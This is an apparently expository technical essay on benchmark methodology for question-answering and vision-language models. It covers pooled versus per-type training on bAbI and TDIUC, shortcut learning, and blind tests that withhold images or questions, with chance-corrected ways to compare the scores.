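With a group mean of 60% and a strength of 20, the estimate for a type with 9 of 12 correct moves from 75% to 66%, while the estimate for a type with 375 of 500 correct moves only to 74%. In practice the evaluator estimates μ and ν from the data too. The pooled estimates are more stable on average, but the method assumes that the types resemble one another. A small type may have an unusually high score because it has a shortcut, and pooling would pull that score towards the others and make the shortcut harder to spot. The raw counts should therefore appear next to the pooled estimates.

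## Training on all question types together or on each type separately

The same score on counting questions can mean different things depending on what else the model was trained on. Suppose two models score 60%, one trained only on counting questions and the other on every question type in the benchmark, including colours and sports. The first score shows that the method can learn to answer counting questions when it has nothing else to learn. The second also shows that one model can recognize a counting question among other kinds, and that learning the other types did not ruin its counting.

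A model can reach the majority baseline on counting questions without using the question or the image if it is trained only on counting, but not if it is trained on all question types together. Kafle and Kanan trained a classifier on all of TDIUC's question types, giving it the image but not the question. As a result, it scored 0.30% on counting and 0.92% on colour. If it had been trained on only one of those types, it could have scored about 36% on counting or 23% on colour by always giving the most common answer.

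In pooled training, the types can also help or harm one another. Learning to find a man's tie for a colour question may help a model find ties to count, but the types also compete for a network's limited capacity. A third model would separate these effects from the difficulty of identifying the type. It would train on all the questions together but receive the correct type label with each one, both in training and at test time. If a type's score is P under pooled training, S under per-type training and L with the labels, then:

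P − S = (P − L) + (L − S)

The first bracket is the effect of having to infer the question type, and the second is the net effect of learning from questions of other types. Without the third model, a comparison gives only the sum of the two effects.

A breakdown of scores by question type doesn't show whether a model was trained on all types together or on each type separately, so readers have to check how the paper describes its training. Researchers have sometimes put scores from both kinds of training in one table.

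### Twenty text tasks trained both ways

*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced bAbI, a set of 20 text-only tasks. A simulation moves a few characters between rooms and has them pick up, drop and hand over objects. A program then turns these events into short stories with questions. Each task is a question type with its own training and test questions. Task 1 needs one fact ("Mary travelled to the office. Where is Mary?"). Task 3 needs three, for example to work out where an apple was before it was in the kitchen. Task 4 depends on word order. "What is north of the bedroom?" and "What is the bedroom north of?" use the same words but have different answers.

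In *End-To-End Memory Networks*, Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015) trained a network on all these tasks together and on each one separately. The network stores each sentence of the story as a list of numbers, called an embedding, compares it with an embedding of the question, and gives more weight to sentences that match better. It adds the weighted sum of the sentence embeddings to the question embedding, repeats the comparison with the result, and picks an answer after three rounds. The network starts with no knowledge of language, so a network trained only on task 4 learns everything from that task.

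The fairest comparison is between the two versions that share three features, which the paper labels "PE LS RN". Position encoding (PE) preserves word order, linear start (LS) simplifies the network early in training, and random noise (RN) inserts empty sentences into the stories. The table gives percentage error rates for selected tasks and the average for all 20.

| Task | Per-type, 1,000 training questions per task | Pooled, 1,000 per task | Per-type, 10,000 per task | Pooled, 10,000 per task |
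|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: three supporting facts | 40.3 | 21.9 | 9.3 | 6.8 |
| 4: two-argument relations | 2.8 | 13.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5: three-argument relations | 13.1 | 14.4 | 0.8 | 6.1 |
| 7: counting | 17.3 | 18.3 | 3.7 | 6.6 |
| 9: simple negation | 13.2 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 17: positional reasoning | 51.0 | 40.4 | 40.7 | 41.8 |
| 19: path finding | 82.8 | 88.0 | 66.5 | 75.7 |
| **Mean of all 20 tasks** | 13.9 | 12.4 | 6.6 | 7.5 |

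With 1,000 training questions per task, training on all tasks together lowered the error on ten tasks, raised it on seven and left three unchanged. Sukhbaatar and colleagues concluded that this joint training helps. That holds for the smaller training set, but with 10,000 questions per task, the jointly trained network had a higher average error than networks trained on each task separately. This may be because a network with little data can learn from other tasks what it means to carry an apple to the kitchen, while with ten times as much data, each task supplies enough examples of its own.

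The improvement on task 3 looks real because it also appears in the versions without random noise, where pooling cut the error from 58.8% to 33.1%. The harm to task 4 is doubtful because pooling lowered the error in those versions from 11.6% to 5.7%. The rise from 2.8% to 13.4% may therefore come from an unlucky training run rather than interference from the other tasks.

The two designs also differed in ways unrelated to pooling. The pooled networks used embeddings of 50 numbers and the separate ones used 20, so part of the gain on task 3 may come from a larger network. With the smaller training set, the pooled network made 60 passes through the data and the separate ones made 100. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also trained each network ten times and kept the run with the lowest training error. With separate training they could pick the best run for each task, but with pooled training they had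 to use one run for all 20, which favours separate training on tasks where some runs fail badly.

### When one table mixes the two designs

Henaff, Weston and colleagues (2016), in *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks*, introduced EntNet, which reads a story once, updating a set of memory slots as it goes. The paper's main table lists a mean error of 0.5% on bAbI for EntNet and 3.8% for an earlier network, the differentiable neural computer (DNC). But the EntNet figure comes from training on each question type separately, while the DNC figure comes from training on all types together. According to an appendix, the table uses the DNC's pooled result because no per-type results were available.

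The appendix also gives pooled results for both models. EntNet's best run had an error of 7.38%, almost twice the DNC's 3.8%, so the order reverses. It reverses again in the averages over several runs, which were 9.7% for EntNet and 16.7% for the DNC. The main table doesn't show that, under pooled training, EntNet was more reliable but the DNC had the better best run.

Much of EntNet's decline came from two tasks. The best run's error rose from 2.3% to 63.0% on path finding and from 0.2% to 52.1% on task 16, where a model must infer, for example, that Greg is white because Greg is a swan and another swan is white. All the pooled runs seem to have failed on task 16, since their error averaged 53.3% with a standard deviation of only 1.2 points.

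Dou and Principe (2023), in *Universal Recurrent Event Memories for Streaming Data*, found the opposite on task 16. Their network, MemNet, had an error of 48.5% with per-type training and 0.6% with pooled training. On path finding, its error was 4.7% with per-type training and 87.3% with pooled training. They suspect that the failures come from too little training. In all these papers, errors on task 16 tend to be close to either zero or 50%, so the results of the two kinds of training can differ greatly even when a network only narrowly misses the solution in one of them.

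Dou and Principe helpfully label every column of their results "Single" or "Joint", but the columns can still mislead readers because they sometimes compare different networks. For Sukhbaatar and colleagues' network, they list a mean error of 4.2% for single training and 7.5% for joint training. The 4.2% comes from a larger network with embeddings of 100 numbers and an extra non-linear step. The matching single-training error is 6.6%, so most of the apparent increase in error under joint training comes from the difference between networks. The discrepancy is largest on path finding, where the columns list errors of 2.3% for single training and 75.7% for joint training, but the matching single-training error is 66.5%.

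Pavez, Allende and Allende-Cid (*Working Memory Networks*, 2018) trained their model on all question types together because they considered this a better indication of how well a model generalizes. Their best run had a mean error of 0.4%, and the average over ten runs was 1.7%. Their table of "jointly trained" results also includes two older systems, but they took those scores from Sukhbaatar and colleagues, who do not label them as joint.

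Pavez and colleagues' preference for joint training makes sense if the claim is about a system that people will use, since users don't sort their questions by type. Weston and colleagues also wanted a single model evaluated across all the tasks, without tuning for each one, although their wording could allow one design to be trained separately on each task. Training on each type separately is better for finding out whether a method can learn a skill at all. If EntNet's results had been reported only for joint training, a reader might have concluded that its design could not handle task 16.

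Networks now have little room for improvement on bAbI, whether they are trained on all the tasks together or on each separately. Dou and Principe list a network called MEMO, trained on all the tasks together, with a mean error of 0.21% and no task above 5%. Researchers still use the tasks to study training methods, as in *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025).

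### How one question type can lower the score on another

The bAbI comparisons change all the other question types at once. Kafle and Kanan ran a more targeted experiment on TDIUC, training models with and without the absurd questions. They made each absurd question by pairing a genuine question about an object with a photograph that didn't contain the object. The same wording therefore appears in the dataset both as a genuine question and as an absurd one, whose correct answer is "Does Not Apply".

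Adding absurd questions to the training data lowered the average score of a simple linear classifier that received the question and the image from 57.03% to 51.45% over the eleven genuine types. Its score on activity recognition fell from 48.55% to 24.16%. Kafle and Kanan made no absurd versions of yes/no or counting questions, and the scores on object presence and counting hardly changed (69.50% to 69.43%, and 44.84% to 44.82%). The classifier lost most on types whose wording could also belong to an absurd question, which suggests that this overlap caused the losses.

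The question-only model got nearly all the absurd questions right but scored only 6.77% on genuine questions with the same wording. It appears to have learned a shortcut, answering "Does Not Apply" based on how a question is worded. On those genuine questions, the linear classifier scored 34% and the more complex MCB scored 62.44%.

Adding the absurd questions to MCB's training barely changed its average score on the eleven genuine question types, which was 64.0% without them and 64.1% with them. (The paper prints the first average as 66.07%, which does not match its own type scores.) So whether absurd questions harm the other types depends on how well the model can use the image to tell absurd questions from genuine ones. For a weaker model, a low score on activity recognition may be partly due to the other questions in its training set.

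### Training only on rare answers

Kafle and Kanan also tested whether models get rare answers wrong because those answers are hard or because common answers in the training data bias models away from them. They selected the TDIUC questions whose answers occur fewer than 1,000 times, 46,590 for training and 22,065 for testing. They trained one MCB model on all of TDIUC and another on only the rare-answer questions, then tested both on rare-answer questions.

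| Question type | Distinct answers in all of TDIUC | Trained on everything (%) | Trained on rare answers (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 16 | 6.83 | 84.34 | 77.5 |
| Counting | 16 | 4.87 | 29.83 | 25.0 |
| Activity recognition | 13 | 51.79 | 74.40 | 22.6 |
| Sport recognition | 12 | 71.61 | 93.74 | 22.1 |
| Subordinate object recognition | 385 | 63.90 | 75.89 | 12.0 |
| Other attributes | 625 | 32.80 | 43.37 | 10.6 |
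| Sentiment | 54 | 41.30 | 50.72 | 9.4 |
| Scene recognition | 83 | 61.64 | 66.59 | 5.0 |
| Positional reasoning | 1,300 | 25.16 | 29.59 | 4.4 |
| Object utility | 187 | 16.67 | 17.59 | 0.9 |

They concluded that MCB can learn to give rare answers but favours common ones because that raises its overall accuracy. The results fit this conclusion, but the second version also benefited from a training set with no common answers, so it never had to choose between a rare colour and "white".

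Suppose, for example, that a bus in a photograph looks purplish, and a model's visual evidence favours purple over white by 10 to 1. If white is 40 times as common as purple in the training data, a model that correctly combines this frequency with the visual evidence will favour white by 4 to 1. A model trained without the white examples will answer "purple" from the same evidence. It will score higher on purple buses than the first model, although it is no better at recognising purple.

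The sizes of the gains also suggest elimination. The four types with 16 or fewer answers gained between 22 and 78 points, while the other six gained 12 or less, although the types differ in other ways too. TDIUC has only 16 colour answers, and removing the common ones leaves few to choose from. Guessing among those few would score far above zero, so the 84.34% needs to be compared with a baseline from the rare colours alone.

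Restricting the version of MCB trained on everything to the rare answers at test time would separate the two explanations. If its colour score rose to about 84%, it had already learned to recognize rare colours, but the common answers were outweighing them. If the score stayed low, training on the rare answers had taught the second version something new. The 84.34% score shows how well MCB can tell rare colours apart when it chooses only among rare answers. It doesn't predict how well the model would do on ordinary questions, where every answer is possible.

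### A model that learned to say "yes"

In a third experiment, Kafle and Kanan tested the version of MCB-A (MCB with spatial attention) that had won the 2016 VQA competition after training on two other datasets. They used TDIUC's object presence questions, half of which have the answer "yes". The model got 86.3% of the "yes" questions right and 11.2% of the "no" questions. Its overall accuracy was therefore about 49%, slightly worse than answering "yes" every time.

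The model said "yes" about as often when the object was absent as when it was present, assuming nearly all its errors were a wrong "yes" or "no". The questions were harder than usual, because Kafle and Kanan preferred absent objects that would suit the scene, such as a truck in a street without one. Still, the model's score of 86% on "yes" questions would have looked like good object detection if reported alone.

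After training on TDIUC, MCB-A scored 95.02% on questions whose answer was "yes" and 92.26% on those whose answer was "no". Kafle and Kanan attribute this to the balance of "yes" and "no" answers in TDIUC. TDIUC also supplied hundreds of thousands of presence questions, many written from the same templates as the test questions, and practice with that format may have helped. To measure how much of the gain came from balance, one could train the model on the same number of template questions but make 79% of the answers "yes", as they are for VQA questions that begin "Is there a".

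### Sending each question to a specialist

Some models combine the two designs. In *CQ-VQA*, Mishra, Anand and Guha (2020) built a model for TDIUC that predicts a question's type, which it isn't given at test time, and then passes the question to one of twelve answer classifiers. The colour classifier can choose only among colours, like a model trained only on colour questions, but all twelve classifiers share the parts of the network that process the question and image. The whole network is trained together, with penalties for both wrong types and wrong answers.

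To measure the benefit of routing, Mishra and colleagues removed the type predictor and the separate classifiers but kept the same image and question features. Simple accuracy was 86.26% without routing and 87.52% with it. Arithmetic mean-per-type accuracy was 70.71% without routing and 72.08% with it. The gain is small, perhaps because the wording of most TDIUC questions already reveals their type. The full model also has more parameters and learns from type labels during training, and either difference might explain some of the gain.

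CQ-VQA scored 100% on absurd questions. "Does Not Apply" is the only answer in that category, so the model gets an absurd question right whenever it identifies the type. The score therefore measures only how well the model routes absurd questions by type.

Mishra and colleagues also trained CQ-VQA without absurd questions. Its arithmetic mean fell from 72.08% to 68.69%, which they took as a sign that the model depends on language patterns. Most of that fall occurs because only the first figure includes the perfect score on absurd questions. On the eleven question types shared by both versions, the mean falls from 69.5% to 68.7%.

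*Mixpert* (2025) applies a similar idea to a more recent kind of model. It trains specialist image-processing components on five categories of data (charts, documents, mathematics, text in images, and general pictures). It also trains a router that picks a specialist for each image. The categories describe the image, not the question, so a counting question and a colour question about the same chart would normally go to the same specialist.

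### Further training on a reactor operators' exam

Today's models have usually learned from a broad mixture of data before a researcher trains them further on questions from a particular field. This extra training, called fine-tuning, can change a model's strengths and weaknesses even when all the new questions are used together. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, on 697 multiple-choice questions from exams for US nuclear reactor operators, of which 561 were text-only and 136 came with a figure.

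The researchers fine-tuned the model on 3,577 other exam questions with worked explanations; 652 of the questions had images. They also tried retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant handbook passages and adds them to the prompt without changing the model. One version split the handbooks into fixed-length passages, and the other split them by section. All scores below are percentages.

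| Fine-tuned? | Retrieval | Text-only questions | Image questions | Image minus text (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 47.24 | 71.32 | +24.1 |
| No | Fixed-length passages | 62.21 | 62.50 | +0.3 |
| No | Handbook sections | 62.92 | 71.32 | +8.4 |
| Yes | None | 78.07 | 65.44 | −12.6 |
| Yes | Fixed-length passages | 82.53 | 68.38 | −14.1 |
| Yes | Handbook sections | 79.68 | 69.12 | −10.6 |

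Fine-tuning combined with fixed-length retrieval turned a 24.1-point advantage for image questions into a 14.1-point deficit, a change of 38.2 points. Fine-tuning alone changed the gap by 36.7 points, and adding retrieval changed it by another 1.5. Retrieval alone changed the gap by 23.8 points, and fine-tuning then added 14.4. The effects overlap, probably because both methods supply knowledge of reactor physics, so the total change can't be divided between them in a single correct way. Fine-tuning alone reversed the gap, but neither kind of retrieval did so without it.

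Nearly all of the reversal came from the text-only questions, where accuracy rose by 35 points. Of the 136 image questions, the original model got 97 right, and the version with fine-tuning and fixed-length retrieval got 93. The image score has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the data can't show whether the model became slightly worse at these questions or stayed the same.

It is also unclear why the image questions gained so little. Images were about as common in the training set (18%) as in the test (20%). Hwang and colleagues left the image-processing parts of the model unchanged during fine-tuning, and their retrieval system supplied only text, which may have limited the improvement. They also warn that the text and image groups contain different questions. Figures accompany 29.7% of the questions about plant components but only 6.1% of those about reactor theory, so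 the gap between text and image questions partly reflects differences between subjects.

### Current models with unknown training mixtures

A reader can look up which questions the bAbI networks learned from, but developers of the leading commercial models generally don't publish how much of each kind of data they train on. A high counting score could therefore reflect a better method or more counting examples. Fine-tuning such a model on one question type doesn't recreate per-type training, because the model has already learned from many other types.

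Some open projects do describe their data. *FineVision* (2025) divides a large training collection into categories and rates how much the questions in each depend on the image. Mathematics was rated lower than captioning and general questions about pictures. Training on such a collection may therefore do less to teach a model to use the image in mathematics than in other categories. However, these categories may not match a benchmark's question types.

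For each of several categories of text, *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) trained five language models on 30 billion tokens (short pieces of text) each, with that category making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the data. Because the total was fixed, increasing one category reduced the rest. It then trained the models further and tested how well they handled images. Adding text about the visual world helped at first but soon made little difference, while adding text involving reasoning kept improving visual abilities up to a share of 75%. A score on questions about images can therefore depend on the text a model was trained on before it was given any images.

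Training a model on one type of question can lower its scores on others. *Think, Look, and Revise* (2026) trained a small model to check its answers against the image, mainly on questions about what is visible. The model's score on CV-Bench improved substantially, but it did worse than the original model on MMMU and on MathVista, a set of mathematical problems with images. Adding mathematics and science questions to the training data raised its MMMU score by 1.71 points, its MathVista score by 4.35 and its CV-Bench score by 0.14. The narrow training data had evidently caused the earlier declines, and the broader mixture partly reversed them. The paper also switched off one of the training rewards for the added questions, so the data was not the only change.

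Training on additional tasks can also help a specialized model. *Towards Grounded GI Endoscopy VQA via Multi-Task Learning on Small VLMs* (2026) compared models trained only to answer questions about images of the digestive tract with models that also learned other tasks. The additional tasks raised overall accuracy by 2.74, 1.53 and 1.37 points in three models. The largest gain on any question type was 12.1 points, for questions about polyp size. But both versions of each model were trained on all 18 question categories together, so the experiment doesn't show how a model trained only on polyp size would perform.

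Uneven gains across question types may not reflect better vision. *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) fine-tuned a model on medical image questions and reported gains of 24.7 points on anatomy and 19.5 on colours and labels, two types that should require the image. The paper also removed the images to check whether models relied on them, but only for models without this fine-tuning, on the grounds that fine-tuning may change how much a model relies on images and text. The large gain on anatomy could therefore come from reading the images better, from learning which answers are likely, or from both.

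## Testing a model with part of the question withheld

Even when a model's training data is unknown, anyone who can send it prompts can look for shortcuts by removing part of each question and checking how far the score falls. For multiple-choice questions about images, a complete test runs the same model on the same questions under four conditions:

| Condition | What the model receives | What a score well above chance means |
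|---|---|---|
| Full input | Image, question and options | This is the score that benchmarks normally publish |
| Text-only | Question and options | The model can often find the answer without the image |
| Options-only | Options | Something about the options points to the answer |
| Image plus options | Image and options | The model can often find the answer without the question |

The text-only result is the blind score, and the full score minus the blind score is the vision-blind gap. The evaluator should use the same settings and scoring rule throughout, save the result for every question, and report all four scores for each question type next to that type's chance score or majority baseline. Open questions have no answer options, so their main comparison is between the full input and the question alone.

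The idea comes largely from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise ("A man is playing a guitar on stage") and a hypothesis ("A man is asleep") and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, three research groups trained classifiers on only the hypotheses, which shouldn't be enough to determine the labels. As *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) recounts, classifiers of this kind still beat chance on datasets such as SNLI. The wording of the hypotheses contained clues to the labels. According to *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of such methods, Kaushik and Lipton found reading-comprehension datasets on which a model given only part of the input beat the best systems of the time. VQA research applies the same test with question-only models, which are not given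 the image.

Those early tests required training a new model on the reduced input. Current models can attempt almost any prompt, so an evaluator can give the reduced input directly to the model whose score is in doubt.

### Scores without images

In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues tested four leading models of the time (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) with and without the images or video that accompanied the questions. They used three biomedical benchmarks (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM) and three general ones (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME). Their "mirage score" is a model's accuracy without the images or video divided by its accuracy with them. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy, and averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%.

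The paper also states that in every pairing of a model and a benchmark, the blind score was larger than the number of points the images added, which would put every ratio above 50%. Counts elsewhere in the paper, for three of the models on three of the benchmarks, don't quite match this. Gemini 3 Pro got 335 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions right without images, or 32.1%, and 68.8% right with them, a ratio of 47%. Its ratio on MedXpertQA-MM was 49%. The nine ratios from these counts average 63%. The counts may come from a separate run, but the difference suggests that the 70–80% figure is rough.

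### Leaving the image out silently or telling the model to guess

A blind score depends on how the evaluator withholds the image. For their main results, Asadi and colleagues left the image out but still prompted the model to answer a question from a named dataset based on the image. For multiple-choice questions, they required exactly one answer. They then tested GPT-5.1 with a second prompt that said the image had been removed and asked the model to give its best guess and write down its reason.

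GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks in this comparison when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did better with the silent prompt in 23 subjects, better with the guessing prompt in five, and equally well in two. The result for any one subject means little because subjects average only 58 questions each, but if each prompt were equally likely to come out ahead in a subject, a split at least as uneven as 23 to five would occur less than once in 1,000 tries. On MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 did better or about as well with the silent prompt in every category, including diagnosis, treatment, the proposal of experiments, and perception, where the image should matter most.

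Asadi and colleagues think the model works in two ways. When told the image is missing, it answers cautiously from the text, and when it answers as if there were an image, it also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from one model and the guessing prompt differs in other ways. That prompt requires a written reason, and it includes both an instruction to use the image and a statement that there isn't one. Either difference might lower the score. Whatever the cause, a benchmark designer who looks for weak questions by asking a model to guess will miss some that the same model can answer without the image when it isn't asked to guess.

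Models answer the silent prompt partly because they often don't detect that anything is missing. Asadi and colleagues also wrote 200 questions about images that didn't exist, such as "What is the license plate number shown?" On average, the models they tested confidently described the nonexistent image more than 60% of the time. Adding an instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, perhaps because the model had learned the style of those datasets in training. Both prompts in the GPT-5.1 comparison named the benchmark, so this doesn't explain the difference between them.

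The silent prompt can also produce a blind score that is too low, because some models decline to answer or return nothing. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial and open models on 4,751 questions from ten sources, with and without the images. GPT-5.5 returned an empty response to 78.9% of the questions without an image and to 38.4% with one. Counting every empty response as wrong would make the model look unable to answer blind, when it had not answered most of the questions. Ahmed and colleagues therefore calculated the gap between scores with and without images using only questions that had a usable response in both conditions. For GPT-5.5 that left 805 questions, which are probably not typical of the rest.

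On MMMU-Pro, Ahmed and colleagues' five models averaged 6% without the images and 10% with them, both far below chance, while the three models in Asadi and colleagues' counts scored 45–50% blind. Ahmed and colleagues limited most models to 128 tokens per answer, which cut off long answers, many of them probably before the model had named an option. A blind score is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt, the length limit, and what shares of the responses were answers, refusals and blanks.

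### The ratio and the gap

Asadi and colleagues' ratio doesn't subtract the accuracy expected from chance. Suppose a model gets 75% of yes/no questions right with the image and guesses at random without it, getting 50% right. Its ratio is 50/75, or 67%, which suggests that two thirds of its performance doesn't depend on the image, even though its correct answers without the image all came from guessing.

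If F is the full score, B the blind score and c the chance score, three ways to compare F and B are:

- ratio = B / F
- vision-blind gap = F − B
- chance-corrected gap = (F − B) / (1 − c)

The last formula comes from correcting both scores for chance, as described earlier, and subtracting one from the other. Invented results for three question types show how the measures differ:

| Question type | Chance | Full | Blind | Ratio | Gap (points) | Chance-corrected gap (points) |
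|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 50% | 75% | 50% | 67% | 25 | 50 |
| Open | about 0% | 75% | 50% | 67% | 25 | 25 |
| Four options | 25% | 26% | 25% | 96% | 1 | 1.3 |

The ratio and the plain gap are the same for the yes/no and open questions, although the model is guessing on the yes/no questions and answering half of the open ones correctly. Only the chance-corrected gap shows this difference. On the four-option questions, the model is barely better than guessing even with the image, so the ratio of 96% does not show that it relies heavily on text.

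A low ratio can also mislead. Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG*, wrote 35 questions about figures in scientific documents and checked that neither the captions nor the surrounding text contained the answers. Four models scored 0% when given only text, so their ratio was 0%, the best possible. But with the figures, they still got only two to four of the 35 right.

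The next table shows the measures calculated from the counts in Asadi and colleagues. It also includes a version of the ratio that subtracts the chance score from both scores before dividing. The chance score is 20% on MedXpertQA-MM, which has five options per question, and 25% on the four-option version of MMMU-Pro that Asadi and colleagues used.

| Benchmark | Model | Full (%) | Blind (%) | Ratio (%) | Ratio with chance subtracted (%) | Gap (points) | Chance-corrected gap (points) |
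|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 67 | 52 | 22 | 27 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 75 | 64 | 17 | 21 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 49 | 31 | 40 | 50 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 63 | 45 | 28 | 37 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 73 | 57 | 18 | 25 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 55 | 35 | 36 | 49 |

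Subtracting chance lowers every ratio by 11 to 20 points, but all the blind scores are still well above chance, so the main finding holds in a weaker form. The order of the models within each benchmark doesn't change, but the correction matters more when comparing benchmarks or question types with different chance scores. Asadi and colleagues conclude that medical benchmarks are the most open to blind answering, but the version of VQA-RAD they used consists of 430 yes/no questions. On such questions, a model that guesses at random when the image is withheld has a ratio of at least 50%, however well it uses the image when it has it, so VQA-RAD's format probably accounts for part of its high ratio.

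A small gap may only mean that the model already answered most questions correctly without the image. If it scores 80% blind, the image can add at most 20 points. Correcting for chance doesn't fix this problem. As with single scores, the majority baseline is a better value for c when one answer is much more common than the others.

A small gap can also mean that the model can't use the images. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, images raised the average score on MedXpertQA-MM by one point (from 41% to 43%, with the scores and the difference rounded separately), while Gemini 3 Pro gained 40 points on the same benchmark in the counts above. The gap therefore depends on both the model and the benchmark, so results from one group of models can't establish that a benchmark's images are unnecessary.

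Ahmed and colleagues' data also show why these comparisons need to be made by question type. Across 50 pairings of a model with a question source, images tended to help less where models more often gave an answer blind (a correlation of −0.41). Most of this pattern came from the difference between formats, since the correlation was only −0.07 among multiple-choice questions and −0.05 among open questions. Many of the open questions require reading text in a document or photograph, which makes them nearly impossible to answer blind, while many of the multiple-choice questions draw on specialist knowledge.

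### Four conditions on medical questions

In a September 2026 audit, Wang and colleagues ran all four conditions on 7,706 medical multiple-choice questions from six datasets. They averaged the scores of 13 configurations of open models, counting the same model with and without extended reasoning as two. Random guessing would score about 22%.

| Condition | Accuracy (%) | Corrected for chance (%) |
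|---|---|---|
| Full input | 62.63 | 52 |
| Text-only | 53.96 | 41 |
| Image plus options | 43.84 | 28 |
| Options-only | 29.71 | 10 |

The models scored only 8.67 points lower without the image. With only the options, they reached 47% of their full score, but much of that is what guessing would earn. Subtracting chance from both scores lowers the share to 19%. Most of the score without the image came from combining the options with the question, which in medicine often contains the patient's history and symptoms.

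Running all four conditions also shows that how much the image helps depends on what else the model is given. Adding the image to the options alone raised accuracy by 14.13 points, but adding it to the options and question raised accuracy by only 8.67 points. The image and the question partly supply the same information, so an evaluator who ran only one of these comparisons would get an estimate of the image's contribution that depended on which one they ran.

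A model can score well without the images and still make good use of them when it has them. GPT-5.4, which the 13-configuration average leaves out, had the highest blind score of any prompted model in the audit, about 61.6%. It also had the largest gap between its full and blind scores, 11.7 points. The smallest Qwen3-VL model had a blind score of about 35% and a gap of just 2 points. The ratio of blind score to full score is 94% for the small model and 84% for GPT-5.4, but the small model's ratio is higher mostly because it could do so little with the image.

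The gap between full-input and text-only scores also varied widely between datasets, which a single average over all six would hide. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, gained 3 points from full input on MedXpertQA-MM and 15 points on the health and medicine questions in MMMU. It gained 25 points on the corresponding questions in MMMU-Pro, a harder version that excludes questions text-only models could solve. MMMU-Pro has only 286 health and medicine questions, but the difference is far too large to be explained by the small sample.

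### Answering text questions from the options alone

Evaluators can run the same kind of test on benchmarks without images by withholding the question and showing only the options. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found language models generally beat chance this way, and notes that it remains unclear how they do it. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models on 1,000 questions each from ARC (school science), MMLU and SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects), with and without step-by-step reasoning.

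All 12 models scored well above chance when given only the answer options. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where chance is about 25%. Reasoning significantly raised options-only accuracy in only 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 25 when the question was included. One might expect reasoning to help more often with options alone if the models were exploiting subtle patterns, because it could help them find more of these patterns. Asking for longer reasoning made little difference to options-only accuracy.

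The prompt affected scores here too. Balepur and colleagues had told the models to use any strategy necessary. When they switched to a standard evaluation prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's options-only score on ARC with reasoning fell from 48.4% to 41.3%. They attribute such drops mainly to models declining to answer. Adding "I don't know" to the options lowered GPT-5 Mini's score from 52.9% to 48.5%. All these scores are far above chance, so willingness to guess explains only a small part of the result.

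Balepur and colleagues then read 180 of the models' written reasoning traces on ARC to see how they chose their answers. Some traces relied on superficial cues. One question asked which item demonstrates an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat), and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine, the correct answer, because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle as the odd one out.

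More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, or guessed the missing question. When a model guessed the question and chose the right option, its guess matched the real question's meaning 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when it chose the wrong option. Balepur and colleagues therefore argue that success with only the options does not always indicate a flaw in the benchmark, because inferring and answering a question uses much of the knowledge the benchmark is meant to test.

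The argument is persuasive for some questions, but the traces can't fully establish it. A model that had seen the benchmark in training would also tend to recover both the question and the answer. No inferred question matched the original word for word, which makes simple copying less likely but doesn't rule out that the model had seen the benchmark. The model might also have made up the explanations in its traces after choosing an answer. The researchers checked for this in several ways, including by inserting duplicate or nonsensical options into 42 questions. Each model either changed its answer or mentioned the alteration, which suggests that the traces reflect the influence of obvious cues but is weaker evidence that they reflect subtle ones.

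The argument doesn't apply to image benchmarks, even if it is right for text benchmarks. A model that infers a missing science question and answers it has used scientific knowledge, but inferring what a missing X-ray probably shows doesn't involve reading an X-ray, so a correct answer is no evidence that the model can read one.

### Identifying the questions that don't need an image

An average blind score doesn't show which questions a model can really answer without the image, because a lucky guess looks the same as a justified answer. One simple rule marks a question as answerable blind if any model in a group gets it right. Ahmed and colleagues compared this rule with what five models would produce by guessing independently:

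| Format | Questions | At least one of five models right (%) | Expected from guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice | 2,280 | 61.0 | 69.9 |
| Yes/no, without listed options | 536 | 86.2 | 96.9 |
| Other open questions | 1,935 | 17.5 | No chance level |

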